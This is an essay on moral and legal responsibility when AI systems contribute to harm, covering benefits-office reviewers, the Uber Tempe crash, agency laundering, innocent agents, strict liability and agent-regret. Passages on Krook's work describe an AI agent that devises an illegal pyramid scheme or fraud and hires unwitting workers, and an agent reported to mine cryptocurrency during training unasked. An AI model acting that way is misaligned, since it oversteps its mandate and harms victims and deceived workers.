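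A nurse who first estimates that a patient will need 30 days, sees a machine's forecast of 20 and settles on 22 has a weight of 0.8, because she moved four-fifths of the way to the forecast. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the forecast, and 1 means that she adopted it. Whether either weight is good or bad depends on how long the patient actually needed.

An auditor can plant errors to test how reviewers behave during ordinary work. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In a benefits office, the auditor would add files for invented claimants who are plainly entitled to benefits but whom the system appears to recommend cutting off. If the auditor uses real claimants instead, somebody must intercept the decisions so that nobody loses money. The auditor should also plant some sound recommendations. A reviewer who rejects a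 fifth of all recommendations at random will catch about a fifth of the planted errors, so she shows that she can tell the difference only if she rejects the errors more often than the sound recommendations.

A few planted errors are too few to measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes. If she misses all 20, her true catch rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and it takes about 60 misses in a row to lower that limit to 5 per cent. Planting many errors at once will overstate her catch rate, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so it is better to spread them over several months.

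Planted errors are a fair test only in the reformed office, where the reviewer has files to read. On her original screen, planted errors would look exactly like correct recommendations, so she would miss nearly all of them however hard she tried.

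## Deciding who answers for the harm

An investigator who knows what the reviewer saw, whether she could refuse and how readily she approved still has to decide who should answer for the families' loss of benefits. Answering for a harm can mean several things. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) starts from a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain caused the wreck and neglected his duties, so a court convicts him of criminal negligence, but his employer pays for the lives and property lost.

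When someone acts on an AI's direction, it helps investigators to ask separately who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who owes the victims an explanation and who owes them compensation. Much of the dispute about responsibility gaps comes from treating these as one question.

### The responsibility gap as an argument

Andreas Matthias concluded in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that society must either do without machines that keep learning after they leave the factory or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime and asked who might answer for it. The programmers could not predict what it would learn, and the commander did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody should use such weapons, because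 a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

Their arguments can be combined as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control what brought it about.
2. Some systems cause harm in ways that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or control.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for such harms.
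5. So there are harms for which somebody ought to be responsible but nobody is.

Some philosophers reply that a person chose to start the system, which denies the first premise. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once somebody presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement that nobody had designed. Calderonio holds that the robots decided nothing, since they only executed a program that allowed them to adapt, and that they would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

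This reply shows that some human choice always led to the harm, but not how much responsibility comes with that choice. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for the improvised part, because that person could neither foresee nor control it. That concession brings back the first premise. The reply can also lead us to hold the wrong person responsible. In the benefits office, the person who starts the software each night may be a technician with no say in what it does. It would be fairer to look for whoever decided to run the system and set its limits.

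Peter Königs (2022) attacked the fourth premise, arguing that its defenders had not given a good enough reason to worry about a responsibility gap. Nobody is responsible for a storm, but a family that loses its income to software has a complaint that a storm victim lacks, because an office chose to install the software.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the argument runs several problems together. They distinguished four gaps:

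- A culpability gap exists when there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame or punish.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain their own conduct to those it affected.
- A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, a court or a parliament.
- An active responsibility gap exists when designers, managers or users do not recognise what they ought to do to prevent harm.

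The numbered argument supports only the first of these gaps. The others do not depend on its second premise, because even a simple, entirely predictable program can leave an office unable to explain its decisions. If the reviewer's software were a fixed checklist, its makers could foresee every result, but the reviewer would still have no reasons to give a claimant. Closing one gap may leave the others open. For example, a court could convict the office manager of misconduct without any claimant learning why her payments stopped.

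### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues, writing in September 2026, deny the first premise for one kind of responsibility. They call it strict moral answerability, and their example is again the professor whose AI agent handles her correspondence. Suppose the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have anticipated, although she had given it sensible instructions and checked its work. They hold that she must still answer for the leak. Their reasoning has three steps:

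1. A role brings a duty to guard other people against certain harms. Hers includes protecting the unpublished work of her collaborators.
2. When such a harm occurs, the people whom the duty protects may demand an account. She can justify what happened, offer an excuse, show that the harm fell outside her role, deny that her agent caused it, or apologise.
3. She owes this account even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

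The third step answers an objection from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that people cannot answer for a harm if they had no chance to respond to the reasons against causing it. Baum and colleagues adopt co-author Maximilian Kiener's reply that someone who could not react at the moment of harm may still have had the chance to prepare, and that preparing is itself a way of responding to those reasons.

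Blame comes later, and only if the professor can neither justify nor excuse what she did. Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided up. If her instructions were reasonable and the software ignored them, she and its supplier each owe a full account.

The theory closes the gap in explanation but leaves a gap in blame wherever nobody was at fault, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks a death must lead to punishment. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay. Their account suits the benefits office better than the courier's fraud because they set aside cases with several agents and several people giving instructions. In the office, the manager could take precautions because he chose the system, set the pace and decided what appeared on the screen. The reviewer had almost no chance to do so, and the duty to answer therefore falls mainly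 on the manager.

### The crash in Tempe

People often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples included the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

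The best-known case for testing the idea happened in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly or determined that she was moving into the car's path.

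Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, her conviction could become a misdemeanour. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber. Because Vasquez made a plea agreement, there was no trial in which a court could have divided the responsibility. Devitt (2023), in a chapter on civilian harm in war, incorrectly writes that a judge found the operator solely liable.

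The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and said her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when automation usually works. Devitt describes how Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver instead. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that, with that system on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes the board's chairman calling the collision "the last link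 of a long chain" of decisions by the company.

Vasquez does not fit the idea of a crumple zone perfectly, because she had far more control than the reviewer. She could see the road, she could brake, and watching the road was her job. Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone, which was open to a messaging program that Uber employees used. If the lawyers were right, her employer had supplied the distraction. Either way, she failed at a task that people can do briefly but do badly over several hours, as decades of research on vigilance had shown.

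It is therefore fair to blame her for part of what happened. Elish's idea explains what is wrong with blaming her for the rest. Several people at Uber had made the crash more likely, but only she, the last person in the chain, faced a criminal charge. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, which compensated them without obliging anyone at the company to explain in court why the emergency braking was off.

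### Agency laundering

An organisation can also hide its own part in a decision, which Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with honest income to hide its source. An organisation launders its agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. It is responsible for some matter, such as who receives benefits.
2. It gives a system, a procedure or another person a part in causing the outcomes.
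3. It states or implies that this system, procedure or person is reliable, neutral or otherwise fit for the job.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far it caused the outcomes itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give a proper account of what it is responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If an office hands decisions to software and says openly that it chose the software, knew the error rate and accepted it for stated reasons, everyone can see that the office made the choice, even if the choice was a bad one.

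Rubel and colleagues compare two American cases. Schools in Houston used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test scores, and removed teachers it rated ineffective. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that progress depends on much besides the teacher, and the American Statistical Association had noted in 2014 that most studies found teachers had a small effect on scores. A teacher could not have a single score checked, because correcting one meant recalculating all of them. The explanation the teachers received for losing their jobs was therefore probably false.

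In the other case, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after reading a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 because the judge had given other reasons for it, but it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, since the judge remained answerable for the sentence. They admit that the judge might have seen the score first and found his reasons afterwards. The experiments on automation bias make that worry more serious, since pilots who had shut down a working engine later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

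In the benefits office, the manager can launder his agency in two ways. He can tell an angry claimant that the system identified her case, and he can tell a journalist that a trained officer approved it. Rubel and colleagues point out that putting a human in the loop can hide an organisation's responsibility as effectively as using a machine can. They add that a company can also launder its agency by claiming that there is a responsibility gap. An investigator can test the manager by asking him to explain why he bought this system and set this pace, without appealing to the software's output or the officer's judgement.

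### Whom observers blame

Experiments suggest that people who hear about such cases do not reliably correct for either problem. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had made errors, as happened in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less than its error seemed to deserve.

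Researchers have also tested how following or overriding a machine affects blame. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. If an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor's decision more reasonable when the doctor followed the advice than when the doctor rejected it. If the system had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the decision. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had mock jurors consider a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient when an AI system had spotted the bleed, but only about half did when the system had missed it too. Fewer sided with the patient if they also learned how often the system gave false alarms.

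In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reported a laboratory experiment in which people who had delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment for bad results more easily than people who had delegated it to another person. Agency laundering may therefore work, at least with strangers in a laboratory.

These studies are clearly limited because participants read short invented stories, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The doctors in the stories could also examine their patients, whereas the reviewer had nothing to examine. Still, the findings give her a practical reason to approve what the software recommends. Observers may well excuse her if she follows it and it is wrong, but they could be harsh if she overrides it and is mistaken. The findings also give the courier's lawyer a reason to explain early on what the platform and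 the client could see, because people may otherwise focus on the courier.

### The poisoned apple and the innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people whom others use to commit crimes. In *Saunders and Archer*, an English case from the 1570s, John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. Alexander Archer advised him to use poison and got it for him. Saunders hid it in a roasted apple and gave it to his wife, who ate a little and passed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders said that apples were not good for small children, but he let the girl eat it rather than give himself away. She died, though his wife recovered.

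Saunders was guilty of murder, although he had not handed the apple to the child or wanted her dead. His wife had handed it to her but was guilty of nothing, because she did not know about the poison. She was an innocent agent, and the law treats an innocent agent's act as the act of the person who used them.

The judges in that case were more concerned with other questions, so it is more useful as an illustration of the rule than as authority for it. *R v Michael* (1840) is a clearer authority. A mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said that it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, where the nurse's five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court held the mother guilty of murder, even though she had intended the nurse, not the nurse's child, to give the laudanum. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to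 do what would be a crime if they did it themselves.

If somebody used an AI agent to run the courier's fraud, the rule applies as usual. That person is guilty of the fraud even though software passed on the instructions. The courier is an innocent agent as long as he lacked the guilty mind that the offence requires.

How much the courier had to know depends on the offence. Fraud in England requires dishonesty, so he would be safe from that charge. He is at greater risk if he moved the proceeds of crime, because English money-laundering law covers a person who merely *suspects* where the property came from. If he thought the parcel might well contain stolen money and delivered it anyway, he could be guilty even if he had not deliberately avoided finding out more.

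Innocence does not prevent an arrest, either. Siti Aisyah, one of the two women who smeared nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam, spent two years in custody before prosecutors dropped the charge against her. In *R v Cogan and Leak*, a rape case from 1975, the victim's husband had led Cogan to believe that she consented. A jury still convicted Cogan, and he went free only when the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Krook (2026) understates this risk in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* when he wrongly writes that prosecutors did not charge Cogan.

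### When no human intended the crime

Krook considers cases in which nobody is in Saunders's position. In one, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through a gig-work site to register the company and organise its meetings. The user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one. The agent has no legal personality, so a court can't convict it. Each worker knows only part of the scheme. The innocent agent rule holds the person who used someone else to commit a crime guilty in place of the person they used, but here nobody behind the scheme had a guilty mind.

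The argument is sound for crimes that require intention. The judges' reasoning about Archer in the poisoned apple case extends it. They thought he was not an accessory to the girl's murder, because he had helped with a plan to kill somebody else. Similarly, a user who sets an agent to commit one crime may escape conviction for a quite different crime the agent commits on the way.

Krook makes the gap look larger than his evidence shows. He lists four parties in each of five scenarios and finds that only one of the 20 is clearly liable, while nine are not liable. But five of the 20 entries are for the AI agent itself, which is never liable, and a scenario with one guilty user and three innocent parties has no gap. The figures count parties, so they don't measure how often a crime would go unpunished. The evidence from RentAHuman also points mostly to people who deliberately use automation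 for fraud. However, agents do sometimes break rules unasked. Krook cites researchers at Alibaba whose agent began mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to.

Convicting an AI agent would not help much because, as Krook points out, its user could open a new account and start again, and a penalty on the whole model would affect every other user. He proposes instead making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for society-wide harm. Under strict liability, a court could hold them responsible without proof of intention or carelessness.

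### Whether strict liability punishes the person who was used

Strict liability is reasonable in some cases. It already applies to companies that pollute rivers, because it makes them careful and spares victims from having to prove what happened inside a factory. Krook also notes that when a client uses a false identity, the worker may be the only human the police can find.

That last point is a reason to worry about the proposal. Krook himself says the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Removing the need to prove knowledge would make this easy and would turn the courier into a moral crumple zone by law. Saunders's wife would also have been convicted under such a rule.

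The deterrence argument for holding the courier liable is also weak. Even if he had known he would be strictly liable, he could not have opened the parcel, and a fraudulent client would have lied if asked about it. His only safe course would have been to refuse all parcels from strangers, which would have driven honest couriers out of the work and left it to people with less to lose. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here that is the user, who sets the agent's goal and spending limit, or the platform, which can verify clients and see a whole series of errands when each worker sees only one.

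Krook could reply that he means to cover only risks that are common knowledge. When he discusses workers, he proposes less than strict liability. They would be liable if they knew the essential facts of the crime or, in future, if they failed to take reasonable care. He gives the example of a worker who accepts a huge transfer of money without checking where it came from. Blaming that worker seems fair, but only because the worker ought to have noticed the risk, which is a test for negligence. So the proposal either punishes people who could not have known better or is not strict liability.

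The objection has less force against users. Krook compares them with the keepers of dangerous animals under the English Animals Act 1971. Under that act, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if it had always been gentle, whereas the keeper of an ordinary dog is generally liable only if they knew it had a dangerous trait. A user who gives an agent money, an open-ended goal and no supervision is more like the tiger's keeper than the courier is. The act requires keepers to pay damages but does not make them criminals, so a similar rule for users would compensate victims without convicting anyone who had no guilty mind.

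### Who answers in the two invented cases

The table assigns each kind of responsibility separately. These are moral judgements, and a court might disagree with any of them, especially on who must pay.

| | Caused the harm? | To blame? | Owes an explanation? | Owes compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Yes, in part | A little, if she could have raised a doubt and did not | Only of what she saw and did | No |
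| Benefits office and its manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, to each claimant | Yes |
| Software supplier | Yes, in part | If it hid or ignored known errors | Yes, of how the system works and fails | Perhaps a share |
| Courier | Yes, in small part | Not for the photograph; for the parcel only if he suspected something | Only of what he saw and did | No |
| Client who set the agent's goal | Yes | If they intended the fraud or were careless | Yes | Yes |
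| Platform | Yes, in part | If it ignored warning signs | Yes, of who the client was | Perhaps, if nobody can find the client |

The reviewer helped cause the harm, because payments continued until she pressed approve. But she could not tell a correct recommendation from a mistaken one, so it would be unfair to blame her for any particular family's loss. At most, she is to blame for not asking how often the system erred, and only if she could have asked without risking her job. If her name is the only one in the file, the investigator should add the names of the people who chose the software, set the rate of 120 an hour and left the reasons off the screen.

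The office would owe its claimants an explanation and their money even if the manager had done everything right. It chose this way of deciding their cases, it alone can restore the payments, and it can spread the cost more widely than any family can. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the state promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each, without first having to prove which official was at fault in each case. The office's compensation should cover both the arrears and the harm that followed from losing the payments, such as a family's eviction.

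If a person planned the fraud in the courier's case, that person is guilty of it through an innocent agent and owes the victims everything they lost. If the client only told the AI agent to make money, and the AI agent invented the fake shop, the client may have committed no crime. The client should still have to account for the instruction and repay the victims, because the client supplied the goal and the funds and could have set limits, though current law may not always require this. If the client has disappeared, the platform is the next best source of repayment, particularly if it let the account operate without checking who owned it.

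The courier owes the investigator the listings and messages for both errands and a truthful account of what he noticed. He does not owe the victims damages. His fee probably came from the victims' money, and he may prefer to return it, but someone paid for honest work can usually keep the payment even if the client turns out to be a thief.

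## Judging what an innocent participant should feel

The courier may want to give back a fee that he is entitled to keep. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, thought that a wish of this kind could be rational. He gave the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. In the essay *Moral Luck* (reproduced on the website Information Philosopher), he observed that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. The passenger may be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver can think that he killed the child.

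Williams called this feeling agent-regret, the regret people feel for harm they themselves caused, even without fault. It often makes them want to do something for the victims. Friends will tell the driver that he was not to blame, and Williams thought they were right to try to comfort him, but he also thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted their comfort too readily.

Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, places the feeling between two more familiar ones:

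| | Who can feel it | Does it imply fault? | Does it call for amends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Anyone who knows what happened | No | No |
| Agent-regret | Only the person who acted | No | Yes |
| Remorse | Only the person who acted | Yes | Yes |

An insurer could pay the child's parents, but Sussman explains that, for Williams, no payment from a common fund could replace the driver's own efforts to make amends.

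### Moral luck

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Williams in 1976 with an essay of the same title. Most people accept that we should judge others only for what they can control, yet we constantly judge them for results that depend partly on luck. Suppose the lorry driver had neglected to have his brakes checked. He has little to reproach himself for if no child runs into the road. If a child does and dies because the brakes are weak, he will blame himself for the death, although his negligence was the same. Nagel called this moral luck and doubted that the problem had a solution. He did not think the problem arose for the faultless driver, who will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself.

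The reviewer in the benefits office may be more like the driver with bad brakes. A second reviewer might also never ask how often her software makes mistakes, but happen to have accurate software. Most of us would judge the first reviewer more harshly because families lost their homes. Michael Zimmerman, whose strict view of culpable ignorance would excuse many people, argued in 2002 that the unlucky person is responsible for more things but is no more to blame than the lucky one.

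Employers can use Zimmerman's distinction when deciding whom to discipline. If two reviewers both failed to ask the same question and only the one with bad software is disciplined, her employer is punishing her for the supplier's errors. The two women could still reasonably feel differently, since only one of them stopped payments to people who needed the money.

### Whether self-reproach without fault is a mistake

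Daniel Jacobson argues that agent-regret is fitting only when a person deliberated badly, given what they knew or should have known. *Agent-Regret and Regret Consequentialism* contrasts this with a rival view, on which agent-regret is fitting whenever a decision turned out badly. If Jacobson is right, agent-regret is not fitting for a driver who was sober and attentive. His self-reproach would be understandable but mistaken, like the fear of someone who stands on a glass floor and knows it will hold.

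Anyone who thinks this still has to explain why a driver who felt nothing would disturb us. Sussman considers several explanations that don't require the feeling to be rational. People tend to judge themselves leniently, so a decent driver will take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until someone impartial has cleared him. Giving an unnecessary apology also does less harm than failing to give one that is owed. The parents will probably blame him at first, and correcting them then would be cruel, so he has a moral reason to accept their anger without protest.

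These explanations account for a lot, including why friends may rightly talk the driver out of his regret later. But suppose a camera in the cab shows within minutes that he could not have stopped. That removes the doubt about his fault, yet we would still think something was missing in a driver who watched the recording and went home cheerful. The parents' grief gives him a reason to behave gently towards them, but it doesn't establish what he should feel.

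Susan Wolf proposed that the driver shows an unnamed virtue, an acceptance that our actions affect others in ways we can't foresee or control. Sussman objects that Wolf has removed the self-reproach and the wish to make amends, leaving only a sorrow that the driver's family could share, because they too can wish he had not been the one driving.

His own defence of agent-regret starts from the moments before the collision:

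1. The driver is innocent, but he threatens the child's life. Someone waiting at the junction could rightly ram the lorry to stop it, even knowing that he was blameless.
2. Bad luck has therefore made him and the child's family enemies for a few seconds, without anyone doing wrong.
3. When the danger is over, both sides need to acknowledge to each other that they are no longer enemies.
4. We have no separate ritual for doing this, so we borrow the one for wrongdoing. The driver asks for forgiveness, and the parents should tell him that he does not need it.

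Sussman compares this to eating at a restaurant with his richer father. He always sincerely offers to pay, though he knows that his father will and should refuse. The driver likewise asks for forgiveness expecting others to excuse him. In the 2018 version of his paper, which Alexander quotes, Sussman writes that the driver should even "put up real resistance to our attempts to exonerate him". He need not resist for ever. If the parents still refuse to excuse him long after their first anger, he may gradually excuse himself.

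This account also explains why we feel no matching pride in accidental good. A cyclist who knocks a child out of a lorry's path by mistake will be glad, but the parents owe him no special gratitude, because he and they were never enemies. It explains less convincingly why the driver must reproach himself, since two parties could acknowledge the end of a conflict without either posing as a wrongdoer. Sussman answers that people can rarely tell a blameless accident from a slightly careless one, so they would struggle to keep a separate ritual for each.

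In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Jake Wojtowicz urges us to look for better, blame-free ways to respond to people who cause harm without fault. He starts from the fact that people understand themselves partly through the particular things they have done, and he considers what tort law and restorative justice could contribute. On this view, telling someone who caused harm that "it had nothing to do with you" is poor comfort because it is false.

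### Whether the reviewer and the courier should feel it

Nobody planned the lorry driver's accident, whereas the courier's errands were part of a scheme and the reviewer confirmed choices that software had already made. The courier and the reviewer may still have more to regret than a bystander, even if the harm is attributed to the plan.

Williams would probably have disagreed. He thought that agent-regret could extend to almost anything a person caused through something they did intentionally. He also suggested that it might apply even more strongly when a person acts with fuller agency than the driver but the act is still "involuntary through ignorance". Both of our cases fit that description, because the courier meant to put the parcel in the locker and the reviewer meant to stop the payment, whereas the driver never meant to hit anybody. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams turned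 to Oedipus, who killed a man on the road without knowing that it was his father, and then had to live as the person who had done it.

An innocent participant still seems to have grounds for this feeling when the harm came from another person's plan. In the poisoned apple case, the law would have excused a visitor who passed the apple to the little girl, as it excused Saunders's wife. But the visitor would surely have felt something the other guests did not.

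Sussman's account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, because it covers people who merely facilitate a threat. A fraud victim who met the courier on his way to the locker could rightly have taken the parcel, even though the courier was innocent. A colleague who knew that a claimant was entitled to her money could likewise have pulled the reviewer's hand off the mouse.

It is harder to say how much they should feel. The courier contributed slightly to a loss of money, and the client could easily have found someone else to do his part. He would not be callous if he felt only a pang about the photograph. The reviewer has more reason for regret, because families may have lost their homes and no payment stopped without her approval. But she has no particular person to feel regret about, because she cannot name anyone she wrongly cut off. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and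 she approves them all, she cuts off about 12 entitled people an hour.

Neither the courier nor the reviewer has an obvious person to apologise to, and on Sussman's account agent-regret no longer has a purpose once there is no hope of an answer. The courier may never learn who the victims were, so he has reason to let go of the feeling sooner than the lorry driver. The reviewer has less reason to let go of it while the office could still identify the families.

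Investigators should be careful about treating these feelings as evidence. We would expect a decent person to apologise even if he had done nothing wrong, so an apology from the courier is not an admission of guilt. His calm proves little either, because Williams's doubts were about a driver who had just seen a child die.

### Entanglement and enmeshment

Two recent ideas might connect a person more closely to what a machine does. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that the designers of autonomous systems ought to take responsibility for the harm those systems cause, even when nobody is to blame for it. His model is vicarious responsibility, in which one agent is in some sense responsible for another's behaviour. For example, a parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window will apologise and pay for the glass. Goetze calls the connection between parent and child moral entanglement,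 and thinks designers have the same kind of connection with their systems. He prefers this solution because it rests on moral norms that people already accept, rather than on rules that a professional body or a court imposes.

The idea suits designers because they made the system what it is. It doesn't suit the reviewer, who didn't shape the software and can't correct it the way a parent can correct a child, or the courier, who had no lasting connection with the agent. Entanglement may still describe how the reviewer feels after years of working beside the same system, much as an honest employee can be ashamed of a dishonest firm. Sussman thinks that parents who take responsibility for their children, and citizens who take it for their country, feel something less like agent-regret than like shame combined with a readiness to answer for another's conduct.

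Alexander's idea of moral enmeshment concerns the people who use a machine. He takes it from Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and sociologist who rejected a sharp division between a person and the tool they use. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour credits the action to the chimpanzee and the stick together. Alexander sees the same union in the creed in which US Marines say that they and their rifles "will become part of each other". If the operator of an autonomous weapon forms one unit with it, he may bear a moral burden for its decisions even though he did not make them.

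Alexander supports this with reports from bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named their robots, mourned destroyed ones with funeral-like rituals, and asked for a damaged robot to be repaired with its own parts so that they would get the same one back. The reports show strong attachment, but grieving for a teammate is different from feeling guilty about what the teammate did. Alexander also quotes research by Victoria Groom and colleagues that seems to count against him. It suggests that people may experience a robot they steer as part of themselves, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. The reviewer does not steer her software, so she is more likely to see it as an unreliable colleague than as part of herself.

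Even if enmeshment is real, it explains only why people feel responsible. Alexander accepts that Latour's theory gives no "unassailable" case for the operator's moral responsibility and claims only that it helps to explain the operator's distress. Feelings like these can be real without matching the facts, as when soldiers who held funerals for robots grieved although no comrade had died. Latour also held that everything that contributes to an action shares responsibility for it, which would leave the reviewer with less to answer for. The theory fits the courier even less well, because he did not want the fraud in the way the chimpanzee wanted the banana, and his role is closer to the stick's.

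Alexander also mentions the ethicist Jai Galliott's suggestion that autonomous systems may injure operators by leaving them too little say. An operator who complains of this is objecting to how somebody used him, not claiming the machine's act as his own.

### The complaint of having been used

The courier can regret moving the parcel and also be angry at being used to move it. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of what is wrong with using people this way in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that we must never treat people *merely* as means. Treating someone as a means is harmless in itself, and every honest customer who pays a courier does it. Kant's example of treating someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he won't. The lender agrees to a loan, but he cannot agree to what the borrower is actually doing.

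Christine Korsgaard developed this point in *The Right to Lie* (1986). The lender thinks he is helping the borrower to have the money for a while, but he is helping him to keep it. Korsgaard argued that the lender's lack of a chance to choose is what matters, not whether he would have given the money away if asked. Onora O'Neill argued similarly in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985) that signs of consent are not enough, because people consent to an action under some description and may know nothing of its more important features. She held that treating people as persons requires making it possible for them to agree or refuse.

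The courier's acceptance of the job in the app is therefore not consent to carrying the proceeds of fraud, and his fee does not change that. Not every client who keeps a purpose private wrongs him, since someone sending a birthday present doesn't have to tell him what it is. A better test, from Korsgaard, is whether the plan depends on the other person's ignorance. An honest courier would still deliver the parcel if he learned that it was a present, but would refuse if he learned that it held stolen money.

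The test has awkward cases. A surprise party also depends on ignorance, but few people think it wrongs the guest of honour. O'Neill's emphasis on the more important features of an action suggests an answer, since friends can reasonably believe the guest accepts harmless surprises from them. The women who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge are a harder case. They knew the government was hiding the purpose of their work and agreed to work in secret, so they accepted more than the courier did. But it is doubtful that someone can agree in advance to build a kind of weapon she has never imagined.

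The reviewer knew what her office did, but she may still have such a complaint, depending on what her manager told her about her job. If he said she was there to catch mistakes when he really wanted a name on each decision, she did a job she had not agreed to. His plan also depended on her not understanding this, because a reviewer who knew she was only providing cover might well have refused.

Williams described a further kind of loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory, and he objected above all to utilitarianism. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. A keener scientist will take the job if George refuses, so a utilitarian would probably tell him to accept. Williams replied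 that this makes George a channel between other people's projects and the best overall result, and cuts him off from the convictions that make his actions his own. He called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and what they most deeply care about.

The reviewer is almost literally a channel, since she receives recommendations and passes them on. She may also face George's argument that if she resigned, a colleague who cares less would take her place. But Williams was writing about somebody who knows what the job is for. The courier had no chance to weigh the fraud against his convictions, so it is more accurate to say that the client bypassed his convictions.

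The courier can consistently regret the delivery as his own act and protest that it served someone else's purpose, because the protest depends on the delivery really being something he did. If the client had stolen his bicycle and carried the parcel on it, the courier would have lost only a bicycle. But the client used his skill and good faith for something he would have refused to do, so the courier lost some say over his own actions.

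### Whether an AI system can use somebody

The complaint is straightforward if a person planned the fraud and an AI agent passed on the instructions. It is less straightforward if the client only told the agent to make money, and the agent devised the fraud and hired the courier. Goetze argues that present systems have no intentions or desires and cannot respond to moral reasons, so they cannot be morally responsible for anything. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), grants that many of them pursue goals and react to their surroundings, but denies that they can take up responsibility for what they do. An agent can therefore use a courier to reach a goal, as it can use a database, but on either view it does him no moral wrong.

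Yet the courier is in the same position as if a human had deceived him, because he never had the chance to refuse. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the example of a gangster to separate a person's attitude from their act. The gangster sees the woman who sells him coffee as a mere tool and would rob her if he stood to gain, but he pays for his coffee and wrongs nobody. The AI agent's case is the reverse, because it has no contempt for the courier but the arrangement still denies him a choice he was owed.

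The client may have owed the courier that choice. A client who gives an agent money and an open-ended goal, and lets it hire strangers without checking what it tells them, is following a policy that no worker could accept if they understood it. Such carelessness about people's consent is less serious than deceiving them on purpose, but the courier can fairly complain about it. He can also complain about the platform if it knew that clients were hiding harmful tasks and did nothing.

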